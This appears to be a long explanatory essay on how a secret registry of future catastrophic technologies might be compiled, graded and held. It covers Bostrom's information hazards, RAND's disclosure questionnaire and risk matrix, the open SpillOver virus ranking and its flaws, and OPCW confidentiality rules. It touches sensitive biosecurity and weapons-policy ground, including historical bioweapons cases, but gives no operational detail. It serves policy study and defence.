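# Restricted registries of future catastrophic technologies: how they would be kept, read and checked

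## What a restricted registry of future catastrophic technologies would be

A hazard catalogue is a systematic record of existing or foreseen technologies that could cause a catastrophe. It becomes a restricted registry when a single body, the custodian, keeps it secure and opens it only to people it has approved, the readers. The idea comes from the study of global catastrophic risk, a field between philosophy, security policy and technology forecasting whose researchers ask what could kill a large part of humanity or cripple civilization for decades. Some of them would like to catalogue dangerous technologies before anyone builds them, so that funders can avoid some lines of research and governments can prepare defences against others. A catalogue good enough for that purpose would be worth stealing, because any entry that explains why a technology could kill millions of people also explains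 part of how to do it. Restricting access is one response to that problem.

### Information hazards

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition includes potential spread, so a document in a locked safe already poses a hazard if someone could carry it out. An entry that wrongly calls a harmless technique deadly is not an information hazard, because the information is false, but it can still do damage by scaring funders away from useful work.

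Nick Bostrom's typology of information hazards lists more than thirty kinds, but only a few of them bear on a registry. The most useful distinction is between data hazards, which come from specific details such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, and idea hazards, which come from a general idea without the details. The idea of using fission to make a bomb, for example, may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs to work out the rest. Sometimes it is enough to learn that something is possible. A custodian who removes every design and sequence from the registry therefore removes the data hazards but leaves the ideas, which are most useful to the people best equipped to act on them.

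Even a catalogue compiled wholly from published papers can be dangerous, because it draws attention to the most harmful ideas in them, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. An adversary looking for the most effective way to do harm has countless possibilities to search, and anybody who picks out the few potent ones has done much of that search for him. The conclusions are more useful to an attacker when the analysts are good at finding civilization's weak points, and more useful still when entries are ranked by severity, as they would be under most grading rules. Concealment can attract attention too. *Spycatcher*, the memoir of a British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it, and an adversary who discovers that someone is hiding an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. On that reasoning, a registry's table of contents needs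 protection as well as its entries, and even the registry's existence reveals some information.

A further kind, the enemy hazard, arises when a hostile party obtains information that makes it more dangerous, as happens after a theft. Another, the development hazard, arises when progress in a field creates capabilities with bad consequences, regardless of who the rivals are. A registry can create a development hazard because analysts who establish whether a foreseen weapon would work have done some of the research needed to build it.

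### The urn of invention

The argument for looking for such technologies rests largely on a later paper, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of gray. A black ball would be "a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has not drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since nobody has had a policy for avoiding them. Nobody can put a ball back either, because people cannot un-invent a technology.

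Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from carrying out illegal acts, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

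His main thought experiment starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. In the imagined case, a nuclear explosion needs only cheap, common materials. Szilard would have wanted his colleagues to stop publishing, but few would have listened unless he explained why, and explaining would have spread the dangerous knowledge. The real Szilard did persuade some physicists to withhold results on fission before official secrecy began, though others refused because they wanted to publish in journals or considered openness sacred. In the imagined case, a government ban on nuclear physics would not keep the secret either, because the researchers it shut out would speculate about the reason until some of them guessed it.

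For these reasons Bostrom calls censorship a stopgap at best, because even perfect secrecy would not prevent independent rediscovery. A delay can still be valuable. He favours differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that, where possible, defences exist before the threats do. A registry fits that policy well, since anyone carrying it out would have to know which technologies are dangerous and which are protective.

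Secrecy suits some dangers better than others. Bostrom distinguishes several ways in which a technology could bring civilization down. In one, destruction becomes so easy that individuals or small groups can cause it, and a closed record clearly makes sense. In another, powerful states gain a strong incentive to strike first, so an entry might tempt the same governments that are best able to run a registry. In a third, a great many people each do a little damage, as with greenhouse gas emissions, and the public can hardly accept limits on an activity if nobody will explain its danger. In a fourth, a technology has a hidden flaw that would surprise its well-meaning developers, who need the warning. Keeping every entry secret under one rule would therefore withhold some of them from the only people able to act.

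### Mapping the technologies in advance

Taken literally, Bostrom's urn model rules out a registry of future technologies, because nobody knows a ball's colour until someone draws it. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an online essay, objects that purely random draws imply that people know nothing about a technology's risk before they invent it, and that independent draws imply that earlier inventions can never make later ones safer. Bostrom accepts much of this. When he discusses which research to slow down, he gives the balls textures that hint at their colours and ties some of them together with strings, so that drawing one pulls out others.

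In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a 2024 comment for the journal *Global Policy*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes surveying possible technologies before they are invented. (The Ye Wenjie effect, named after a character in a Chinese science-fiction novel, is a separate proposal about how totalitarian rule radicalizes people.) Researchers would first chart the "tech tree", a strategy-game term for a diagram of which inventions depend on which others. They would then search it for risks to civilization and assess the capacity to contain them. Finally, someone would suppress the worst threats, ideally by leaving those technologies uninvented. He thinks the tree is worth charting even if nobody takes that last step.

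Ćirković thinks it possible because technology, unlike abstract science or art, always grows through development, testing and optimization, and engineers can normally justify each step by reference to established or neighbouring technologies. His comparison is with a good car mechanic, who does not know the specification of every part but has a compact picture of which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because somebody designed the car and wrote the manual, and the mechanic learned on cars that already existed. For inventions that nobody has yet made, Ćirković points to exploratory engineering, which tries to work out which techniques known physics allows and human scientists could plausibly reach. He also cites forecasting methods that combine expert surveys, patent analysis and simulation into weighted rankings, and that have been applied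 in the aerospace industry. But ranking the options in one industry is a far smaller task than finding options nobody has thought of.

Ćirković acknowledges that the space of possible technologies may be too complex to map, and that if no one has predicted a technology, this suggests its links to present knowledge are weak. The gravest threat may also be something less spectacular than a new bomb, such as a neurotechnology that distorts public discussion across the world. He responds with examples of past pronouncements that proved wrong. Auguste Comte held that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of distant stars, Orville Wright that no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris, and John von Neumann, in 1949, that computers had reached their limits. Ćirković concludes that the burden of proof falls on whoever claims the mapping is impossible, though he admits this does not show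 that the problem can be solved.

The admission matters because the examples prove rather little. They are all impossibility claims that turned out wrong, and people seldom collect the ones that turned out right. They also don't address the point about socially mediated threats. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Michael Nielsen, 2023) gives a stronger reason for doubt. The space of possible future technologies is "far greater than we can possibly hope to explore", and the danger of any one of them depends on its surroundings. Fire is much less of a threat in a city with fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade, and whether a microbe can start a pandemic depends on people's existing immunity. A registry entry that was accurate when written could therefore be misleading ten years later.

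A complete map therefore looks out of reach, but a partial one looks feasible. Nielsen also observes that dangerous weapons rarely turn up by chance and usually come from improved understanding that directs a search. This suggests that analysts could learn something useful about future weapons by following the directions of current research. Bostrom already does this on a small scale when he argues that the world would be better off without cheaper ways to enrich uranium. But a partial map is itself improved understanding, so it would help anyone who read it direct a search for such weapons.

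Ćirković does not say who should hold the map or who may read it, and he does not discuss information hazards. In the science-fiction novel he uses as an illustration, the heroine freely browses a database of every human technology. The question of access matters in practice, because people can avoid developing a catastrophic technology only if someone with influence over research knows where it is on the map. His worry that surveillance powers could slide into totalitarianism seems to apply to a secret map held by a government, though he does not make the connection.

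### What exists now

There is no public sign that any government, company or institute runs a registry of technologies that do not yet exist. This is weaker evidence of absence than it seems, because a well-kept registry would leave few traces. Bostrom makes the same point about successful attempts to suppress science, which would not necessarily appear in the public record. The known lists cover things that already exist. The United States keeps a list of dangerous pathogens, the Federal Select Agent list, and vets the laboratory staff who handle them. *Prometheus Unleashed*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an earlier American policy on research with both peaceful and harmful uses, which applied only to seven classes of experiment or work with a subset of the listed organisms. Companies that make DNA to order check requests against databases of known threats. Software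 engineers keep lists of known flaws in existing programs.

Lists of pathogens and software flaws are useful precedents for a registry's access rules and security, but poor ones for its contents. A laboratory can test a stored pathogen, and a vendor can repair a software flaw and confirm the repair. A technology that nobody has built offers no sample to test and often has no owner to notify. Sometimes the only conclusive check would be to build it. The closest legal parallel is probably the "born secret" rule in the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which classifies all information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, whoever produces it, until the government releases it. That rule covers even ideas that no one has yet had, but it applies to a single subject and is a blanket category with no entries to consult or correct.

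### The dilemma, with 200 entries and 50 readers

Suppose a registry holds 200 entries, some on techniques already in laboratories and others on technologies that exist only as forecasts, and its custodian has approved 50 readers. If every reader may open every entry, there are 10,000 pairings of a reader with an entry, and in each the reader could use the knowledge well or lose control of it. These numbers are made up for illustration and are not recommendations.

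With this registry, officials could fund a vaccine or a detector years before the threat matured, and a research council could decline a grant without waiting for an accident. But as Bostrom notes, risk assessment lowers a risk only if it leads to some countermeasure, and it can raise the risk by generating information hazards. A registry that 50 people read and none acted on would create the same information hazards without reducing any risk.

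Nielsen suspects that naming a "recipe for ruin", a simple and cheap set of instructions for catastrophe, can come close to bringing it about. His example is Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, who told the writer John McPhee in general terms that a crude bomb was simpler than people supposed but refused to go into detail. A physicist named Peter Zimmerman read the account and worked out the design. Nothing terrible followed, partly because the necessary material is hard to make and under international control. Nielsen adds that early warnings about artificial intelligence seem to have inspired several founders of the leading AI companies. Two anecdotes cannot establish how often a warning leads people to pursue what it warns about, but both concern bare ideas, which a registry would have to include to be useful.

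Secrecy lowers that danger but makes errors harder to catch. If one entry in twenty is wrong, ten entries in the invented registry will mislead anyone who relies on them, and only 50 people are in a position to notice. Outsiders cannot correct the errors or contribute defences. Bostrom cites the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that insiders gain status from access to secrets and so overrate the need for them, and that a country that chose openness in peacetime would end up militarily stronger. But a single published insight could cause a catastrophe that no later openness could repair. Bostrom describes two responses, selective restraint and a firm commitment to free inquiry, and does not choose between them.

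The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, once had to assess what amounted to a single entry in such a registry. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who headed the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 bore them out. The resulting report still called further work highly desirable, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In 1954 American scientists predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons for Castle Bravo, a secret test of a thermonuclear device. They had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, and the explosion reached 15 megatons, spreading fallout over inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A small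 group of very able people, checking one another's work in secret, got one of these two calculations right and the other badly wrong, with no reliable way of telling beforehand which was which. More openness might not have caught the Castle Bravo mistake.

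## Deciding what to write down and in how much detail

Someone must decide what an entry will contain before the custodian can decide who may read it. The custodian can omit the hazard, record only a title, record only the defensive needs (the detector, vaccine or material control that would reduce the threat), or record the full mechanism. An omitted entry cannot leak, but nobody can act on it either, and another analyst may later work out the same hazard and publish it without knowing that anyone had worried about it. A title lets a research council recognize a dangerous grant application but gives an expert almost nothing to check. Officials can fund defensive needs, but a request for protection against one particular attack also reveals that somebody thinks the attack would work. Only the full mechanism lets other scientists test the claim properly, but it is also the version an unskilled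 thief would most want.

Even a registry entry that contains only a title can do harm. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recounts that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons at Geneva, Japan concluded that those powers thought such weapons useful. It adds that American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. According to *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), al-Qaeda's deputy leader then began work on anthrax after studying Western biomedical publications, though the plan came to nothing. Al-Qaeda got the idea from public alarm and methods from published papers, and a registry might contain both.

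Analysts outside government have few rules for making this choice. In *Anonymous answers*, a collection of interviews from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, a biosecurity expert says that a government contractor who discovers a new vulnerability must classify it according to a guide, and calls for guidelines for researchers elsewhere. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* (2026) gives research funders a quick screening procedure, but its instructions for projects with no laboratory work, such as compiling a registry, are still under development.

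### Who gains from each extra detail

Lewis and colleagues would ask how much a piece of information helps people with good intentions and how much it helps people with bad ones. They think it a mistake to just place it on a scale from open to secret. How much it helps depends on who those people are. Even with perfect knowledge, only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, but one person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software.

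The value of secrecy also depends on how skilled the likely misusers are. If they are few and highly capable, Lewis and colleagues would share a hazard that is easy to discover, because such people probably know it already or soon will, and defenders benefit from hearing about it. If they are numerous and unskilled, publishing even an easily rediscovered insight can be dangerous, since many of them would never have found it alone. A custodian therefore has to name the probable misuser of each entry before choosing its level of detail. The right level will also change over time. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) reports that the price of custom DNA has fallen more than a thousandfold since 2002, while the number of people able to assemble a virus from it has grown from dozens to many thousands. A small group may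 now be able to use a description that only a state could have used in 2002, so Lewis and colleagues recommend judging the hazard that information will pose in future as well as the one it poses now.

Many dangerous projects need several pieces of knowledge, and the most hazardous is usually the one that is hardest to find. It may be an experimental result, a broadly useful technique or the practical know-how that scientists seldom write down. Information that lets somebody do without a scarce resource is also especially hazardous. In principle, a custodian could record most of a mechanism and omit the piece that is hardest to find. But somebody has to understand the whole mechanism to know which piece that is, so an analyst would still have the dangerous knowledge even if the document left it out.

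Withholding detail can also preserve a mistake. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralize, and a journal let them publish without the genetic sequence because no treatment was known. This limited the number of groups able to work on a treatment. When other laboratories received the organism, they found that the sequence was less novel than the first team had reported and that an existing antitoxin worked. Lewis and colleagues judge that the worst outcome could have been a new terror weapon, well short of a global catastrophe, and that at least limited disclosure would probably have been better.

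They are more critical of a 2001 Australian paper on a modified mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice, because someone might try the same with smallpox, which could threaten civilization. But the Australian government favoured publication, partly because it feared that another team would make a similar change to a contagious virus without foreseeing the result. That is a reason for a registry to at least warn well-meaning researchers, even when it keeps the mechanism secret.

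### RAND's questionnaire and matrix

These principles do not tell a custodian which entry deserves which treatment. The most developed attempt at a procedure for deciding this comes from the Meselson Center, the biosecurity unit of the American research organization RAND. Atanda and colleagues wrote a working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, to help the centre decide whether to publish hazardous information from its own research. RAND also works on subjects that the American rules for listed pathogens barely cover, such as artificial intelligence in biology. The team refined the wording of its questions through a tabletop exercise and trials on real RAND projects, but these cannot show whether a high grade predicts misuse.

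The project's lead researcher completes Part I of the form while preparing the proposal, which usually takes under half an hour. The first question is whether the project is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, create new instances of a known type or amplify an existing one. If the answer is "no" and the organization's leaders agree, the questions end there. If it is "yes" or "maybe", the researcher describes the worrying information, the harm it might cause, who could exploit it and how severe the result would be, then proposes safeguards and a plan for sharing the results. Part I also covers benefits, including unrelated ones that would be lost without the work. The leaders can approve the project, refuse it or stop work until safeguards are in place.

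Part II has 16 questions and takes about an hour. The team completes it within eight weeks of the start and no later than the midpoint, when researchers know better what they are likely to find. The team answers four of the questions with a likelihood score from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain). Six more cover how well the world could cope, including through export controls, prevention, early detection and tracing a culprit, and the team may answer these with "I don't know". At the end of the project, before publication, the team repeats both parts so that reviewers can compare the answers and catch hazards nobody expected.

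To reach a grade, the scorers average the four likelihood scores, then average four consequence scores, which run from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They convert each average into an "anchored" score and find the cell where the two meet on a five-by-five matrix. The cell gives a risk group, which determines a recommended action. The last column of the table below applies those actions to a registry, a use RAND's researchers did not have in mind.

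| Risk group | Action in RAND's framework | Nearest choice for a registry entry |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Proceed with the research | Full entry, possibly public |
| Intermediate | Publish, but leave out hazardous information such as methods or sensitive data | Title or defensive needs |
| High | Do the research, keep the results from the public and share them only with people who need to know | Full mechanism, under restriction |
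| Critical | Do not do the research | No entry |

The critical row is hard to apply to a registry. Halting a project makes sense if nobody yet has the dangerous result, but a registry analyst may already have worked it out. A rule against recording the most serious hazards would also leave gaps where defenders most need warning.

For cases that are novel, severe or hard to judge, the leaders can convene an independent review entity, a board of internal and external experts. It can recommend full publication, publication with some parts removed, restricted circulation or abandoning the work. Its independence is limited because the leaders decide when to convene it and make the final decision. Atanda and colleagues accept that self-regulation can fall short. The weakest point is probably the opening question, because it relies on a researcher with a stake in the project being candid and imaginative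 enough to answer "maybe".

### One entry, graded twice

Suppose an analyst has identified a technique, X, that nobody has yet developed. It could let a small group cause a catastrophe, and there is no defence against it. The numbers that follow are invented, and averages are rounded to the nearest whole number.

If the registry holds only a title, the four likelihood scores might be 1, 1, 2 and 1, because a reader would still have nearly all the work to do. They average 1.25, which rounds to 1. The consequence scores are all 5. Atanda and colleagues note that unlikely but severe events can fall into the intermediate group. The advice for that group is to leave out the hazardous details, which a title-only entry already does.

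If the registry holds the full mechanism, the likelihood scores might be 5, 5, 4 and 5, which average 4.75 and round to 5. The consequence score stays at 5, and no cell in the matrix is worse, so the entry is critical and the advice is to stop. Technique X is the same in both cases, and the grade changes only because the fuller text would help a reader much more.

A description of defensive needs would fall between the two. It might raise the likelihood score to 2 or 3, but if it led someone to build a detector, the consequence score could eventually drop. The matrix scores reflect only the current hazard, so readers can weigh that benefit only by using the written answers and their own judgement.

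RAND's framework is about information that might be published, whereas a registry entry would be kept secret. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that somebody would misuse the full mechanism if it leaked, and the custodian puts the chance of a leak at 10 per cent. The combined probability is 9 per cent, which scores 1 and puts the full mechanism back in the same cell as the title. A custodian that overestimated its own security could use this calculation to justify writing down almost anything. It would be safer to grade the entry as if it had already leaked, and to assess the security separately.

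### Where the probabilities come from

RAND's likelihood scale comes from *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. The directive ties phrases such as "unlikely" and "very likely" to seven ranges of probability. RAND merges the bottom two and the top two, which leaves bands of 1 to 20 per cent, 20 to 45, 45 to 55, 55 to 80, and 80 to 99. The scale helps people to mean the same thing by "likely", but a technology that nobody has built has no record of past misuse to count, so the probability assigned to it is an expert's guess.

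The directive also requires analysts to explain the basis for their uncertainty and to keep their confidence in a judgement separate from the likelihood of the event. The matrix has no axis for confidence, so a score of 3 based on years of experiments goes in the same cell as a score of 3 based on a guess. Lewis and colleagues would normally be more cautious about the guess, because underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it.

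Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that small probabilities cause the most trouble. In their example, likelihoods of 0.01 per cent and 1 per cent fall into the same bin, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. For an event that would kill a billion people, expected deaths would be 100,000 at the lower likelihood and 10 million at the higher. They recommend special care in the corner of the matrix for unlikely but grave events, with direct calculation of expected harm and comparison with other such events. Most entries in a registry of future catastrophes would probably sit in that corner, so these extra steps would become the normal procedure. The intelligence scale starts at 1 per cent, so it has no phrase for a likelihood of 0.01 per cent.

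Scorers will also disagree. A former insider writing in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, says that analysts seldom use the official scale and recalls debates over whether something was "likely" or "very likely". Those are a 4 and a 5 on RAND's scale, so the choice could move an entry to another risk group. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience described similar disagreement over a report that his company and Microsoft had drafted on a pilot project. According to the National Academies' published account, he said that reviewers' opinions varied widely with their tolerance of risk, and that the least tolerant tended to have outsized influence because material is cut until everyone is satisfied.

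The final grade can depend more on the rule for combining scores than on the scores themselves. If three people put the likelihood of misuse at 2, 2 and 5, the median is 2, the average is 3 and the most cautious score is 5. RAND's framework leaves such differences to the organization's leaders. A registry would do better to keep each scorer's number and reasons alongside the final grade, since the person who said 5 may know something the others don't. ODNI similarly wants its customers to hear about significant differences between agencies.

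### The form as a hazardous document

A completed questionnaire could be nearly as dangerous as the entry it is used to grade. It covers the hazard, who might use it, how severe the harm would be, and whether anyone would detect the misuse or trace the culprit. An attacker might find it more useful than a technical paper, because it describes the idea and the gaps in the defences together. Atanda and colleagues also suggest that institutions keep internal logs of projects, decisions and justifications. This is sensible for accountability, but the logs would also be hazard catalogues, and the people who keep them may not think of them that way.

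If an analyst has to write a full description of a hazard to find out that it should stay unrecorded, they have already recorded it. RAND's short first form reduces this problem a little. A custodian could go further by having two or three people discuss a hazard in person, grade it from its title, and write more only if the fuller version would help somebody take a specific action. The custodian should also protect the forms, drafts and spreadsheets as strictly as the entries. One member of RAND's expert panel warned that information is very hard to control once a government has it, even on a need-to-know basis, which is a reason to settle the level of detail before the first copy is shared.

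### The case for open lists

SpillOver, a public website that ranks animal viruses by their potential to infect people and spread among them, takes the opposite approach and publishes everything. *Ranking the risk of animal-to-human spillover for newly discovered viruses* (Grange, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) describes how it ranked 887 viruses, partly using data from a project that tested 509,721 samples from 74,635 animals. Sixty-five experts rated how much each of a list of risk factors mattered, on a scale from 0 to 3. They also declared their own level of expertise, and a self-described master's rating counted sixteen times as much as a novice's. Every virus then received a score from 0 to 5 on each of 31 factors, with 2.5 where the answer was unknown. The tool multiplies each score by the factor's weight, divides by three and adds up the results. Anyone can see why a virus ranks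 where it does and add data.

The aim is a watchlist that scientists can use to decide where to look and which countermeasures to develop. In a statement quoted in Live Science's *These viruses are the most likely to trigger the next pandemic*, Jonna Mazet, one of the researchers, said the tool was meant to start a global conversation and allow scientists to identify threats together in real time. Other researchers used it in a study of Sri Lankan bats, *Detection of Alpha- and Betacoronaviruses in Miniopterus fuliginosus and Rousettus leschenaultii*, to estimate the risk from the viruses they had found by looking up the closest listed relatives.

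Publishing the data also let outsiders find a serious flaw, which they could not have done with a secret list. The twelve top-ranked viruses were all known to infect people, and Grange and colleagues took this as validation. Budeski and Lipsitch (2025), in *Focusing a viral risk ranking tool on prediction*, downloaded the data and noticed that eight of the 31 factors depended on a virus having already infected people or spread among them. When they removed those eight, a standard measure of accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.73. The measure is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen human virus outranks a randomly chosen non-human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Much of the tool's apparent ability to predict which viruses could infect people had come from information about which ones already had.

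Ranking pathogens by spillover may have a deeper flaw. Simony and Kennedy (2026), in *Pathogen host jump risk is not predicted by spillover rate*, argue from a mathematical model that the risk depends on how new a pathogen is to people, since one that has often infected them without taking hold has already had many chances to do so. Yuksel and Mideo (2026), in *Host jumps need not be common just because spillover is*, present this as a challenge to the idea that viruses that spill over often are more likely to emerge. The model cannot yet be applied to real data, so it weakens confidence in existing rankings without supplying a better one.

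The main objection to such rankings is that they advertise targets. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, described the danger to a congressional subcommittee as weapons proliferation, arguing in *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction* (Esvelt, 2021) that recent technology had made pandemics a national-security problem that few people appreciated. At a Senate hearing in 2022, he warned that a list of pandemic-capable viruses would let "a single skilled terrorist" start more pandemics at once than would naturally occur in a century (The Washington Times, 2022). Baum and colleagues, including Esvelt, would also prefer not to make future threats credible by listing them publicly.

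Government officials have raised this objection too. U.S. Right to Know's *Could our nation's newest virus-hunting program cause the next pandemic?* reports that White House officials feared foreign actors could use data from DEEP VZN, a virus-hunting programme of the US Agency for International Development, to make weapons. It also reports that the agency put the programme under review. The publisher campaigns on the issue, which is a reason to treat its account with caution.

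It is unclear how much SpillOver helps an attacker. The sampling project discovered 721 of the listed viruses, so the list does more than rearrange what was already public. But its ranking predicts only moderately well, which makes it a poor guide for attackers as well as for health officials. Esvelt's warning applies much more strongly to a list that laboratory work has confirmed. The ranking's weakness is an uncomfortable defence of openness, because each correction that makes a public list more useful for prevention also makes it more useful to attackers. Budeski and Lipsitch's corrected ranking replaced eight of the original top ten with viruses that nobody has yet found in people.

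A custodian could get some of the benefit of outside checking by publishing its scoring rules and keeping its entries secret. Outsiders could have spotted the eight circular factors from the list of factors alone, but Budeski and Lipsitch needed every virus's score to measure how much accuracy depended on them.

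## Choosing who holds the registry: governments, non-profits, the OPCW and the IAEA

If a custodian publishes its scoring rules but hides its entries, outsiders have to take the entries on trust, so the choice of custodian matters a great deal. The candidates are a national government, a non-profit, and two international agencies that have kept countries' weapons secrets for decades. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a treaty with 193 member states that bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to bombs.

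A good custodian needs experts who can judge whether an entry is correct, and some legal power to punish leaks. It should have little temptation to use what it holds, and other countries should be able to believe that. It also has to last, because an entry may still be dangerous after the people who wrote it have left their jobs. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Custodian | Expertise | Power to punish leaks | Temptation to use the contents | Trust abroad | Staying power |
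|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National government | Broad, including weapons scientists | Strong: criminal law | High | Low, especially among rivals | High, though policy changes with elections |
| Non-profit | Narrow, but can hire specialists | Weak: dismissal and lawsuits | Low for weapons, higher for publicity | Depends on its donors and home country | Low: depends on grants |
| OPCW | Deep, in chemistry only | Weak: needs a state to prosecute | Low for staff, higher for some member states | Broad membership, but bitter disputes since 2018 | High: permanent treaty |
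| IAEA | Deep, in nuclear matters only | Weak: needs a state to prosecute | Low for staff, higher for some member states | Broad membership, but a long quarrel with Iran | High: permanent agency |

### Why secret government assessment can look like weapons work

A government already runs vetting systems and secure networks, and it can imprison people who leak. But it may also want to use the registry's contents. If its weapons scientists met in secret to work out which new technology would kill the most people, a rival government would struggle to tell whether they were planning a defence or an attack.

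The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from developing or keeping microbes and toxins whose type or quantity they cannot justify for protective or other peaceful purposes. The same flask of anthrax can therefore be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful elsewhere, and the convention has no inspectorate to check what it is for. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. Some of the programme's scientists later said their superiors had told them that the Americans were cheating too.

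In September 2001, American journalists revealed three secret projects. The Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ production plant from commercial equipment to find out whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. It also planned to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the American vaccine worked against it. Officials said that the projects were defensive and that the bomblet lacked a fuse and other essential parts. Critics answered that the Biological Weapons Convention allows germs to be kept for protective work but makes no such exception for devices designed to spread them. The United States had also left the projects out of the annual declarations that the convention's members exchange to reassure one another.

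The argument arose again over the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center, which the Department of Homeland Security set up at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Part of the center's job is threat characterization, which means studying how dangerous a given agent would be as a weapon. In 2004 the specialists Milton Leitenberg, James Leonard and Richard Spertzel warned that some of the planned tasks could amount to developing weapons and that other countries might feel free to copy them. Leonard had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention. Supporters replied that nobody can choose sensibly between vaccines without knowing which threats are realistic. The department set up an internal panel to review its projects for compliance. Such a panel may well stop an unlawful experiment, but it can do little to reassure the Russian or Chinese government, because neither can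 see its papers.

A text-only registry should cause less alarm than a laboratory, but analysts who doubt an entry will want to test it, which requires a laboratory. Rivals can also exploit uncertainty about whether the work is defensive. In 2022 Russia claimed that American-backed laboratories in Ukraine were doing weapons work and asked the UN Security Council to order an investigation. Only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. If the existence of a secret American list of future biological weapons became known, the next such accusation would be easier to believe.

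A non-profit has no army to supply, so it avoids most of this suspicion. One possible model is IBBIS, a Geneva non-profit that works on the screening of DNA orders. But a non-profit can only dismiss and sue a member of staff who leaks, and a lawsuit could reveal the secret in court. Its home government could also demand the files, or classify them, at any time. Grants usually run for a few years, and if the funder loses interest, the registry still has to be kept somewhere. A non-profit also couldn't do much by itself against a foreign intelligence service. Even the OPCW has had to leave that defence to its host country.

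### How the OPCW keeps a secret

OPCW inspectors have to enter chemical plants whose owners do not want their processes copied. The *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, part of the OPCW's treaty, therefore limits what the organization can collect and how it stores it. The organization may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and inspectors may not record anything they come across by accident that is unrelated to compliance. Plans and photographs needed for a single site can stay locked up there, and staff should store information at headquarters in a form that does not directly identify the facility.

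Employees can see confidential information only if they need it for their work. Every post has a written description of what confidential information its holder may see, and a state must receive at least 30 days' notice before an employee gains access to information about activities on its territory. Each employee signs a secrecy agreement covering their employment and the next five years, while the underlying duty of secrecy has no end date. A registry could adopt most of these rules unchanged, although five years is a short time for a technology that may be decades away.

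The working rules are in a policy that the OPCW (2017) revised at its annual conference. It sets three levels of classification, based on how much harm disclosure would do to the treaty, or to a state, company or individual. From lowest to highest, disclosing Restricted material would be prejudicial to those interests, disclosing Protected material may cause them substantial damage, and disclosing Highly Protected material may cause them serious damage. A routine letter might be Restricted, an inspection report Protected, and samples and customer lists Highly Protected. In 2024 the staff added a marking, OPCW Official, for unclassified material, according to Melono's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024).

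A document's classification level determines how staff must store and handle it. Who may read it is a separate decision, based on the reader's task. A registry would benefit from keeping the two decisions apart, because otherwise anyone cleared for the highest level could browse everything in it. The criteria for assigning levels would transfer less well. They measure damage to the interests of a state, a company or the treaty, whereas a registry mostly has to guard against people who are not bound by any agreement.

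Ownership is a harder problem, because a state that supplies information chooses its classification level, and nobody may lower that level without the state's written consent. If the state sets no end date, the classification lasts indefinitely. These rules make sense for a factory's trade secrets, but a registry that copied them would let a contributor keep an entry restricted permanently, even after the danger had passed or somebody had found the entry to be wrong.

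### What the OPCW can do about a leak

The OPCW's Director-General must investigate when there is sufficient sign of a breach of confidentiality or when a member state alleges one. The investigation produces a full report for the people directly involved and a version without the confidential material for member states that ask for it. A current employee faces the usual staff discipline. For a former employee, the Director-General can choose from written censure, a ban on future employment and the loss of financial entitlements such as provident-fund money.

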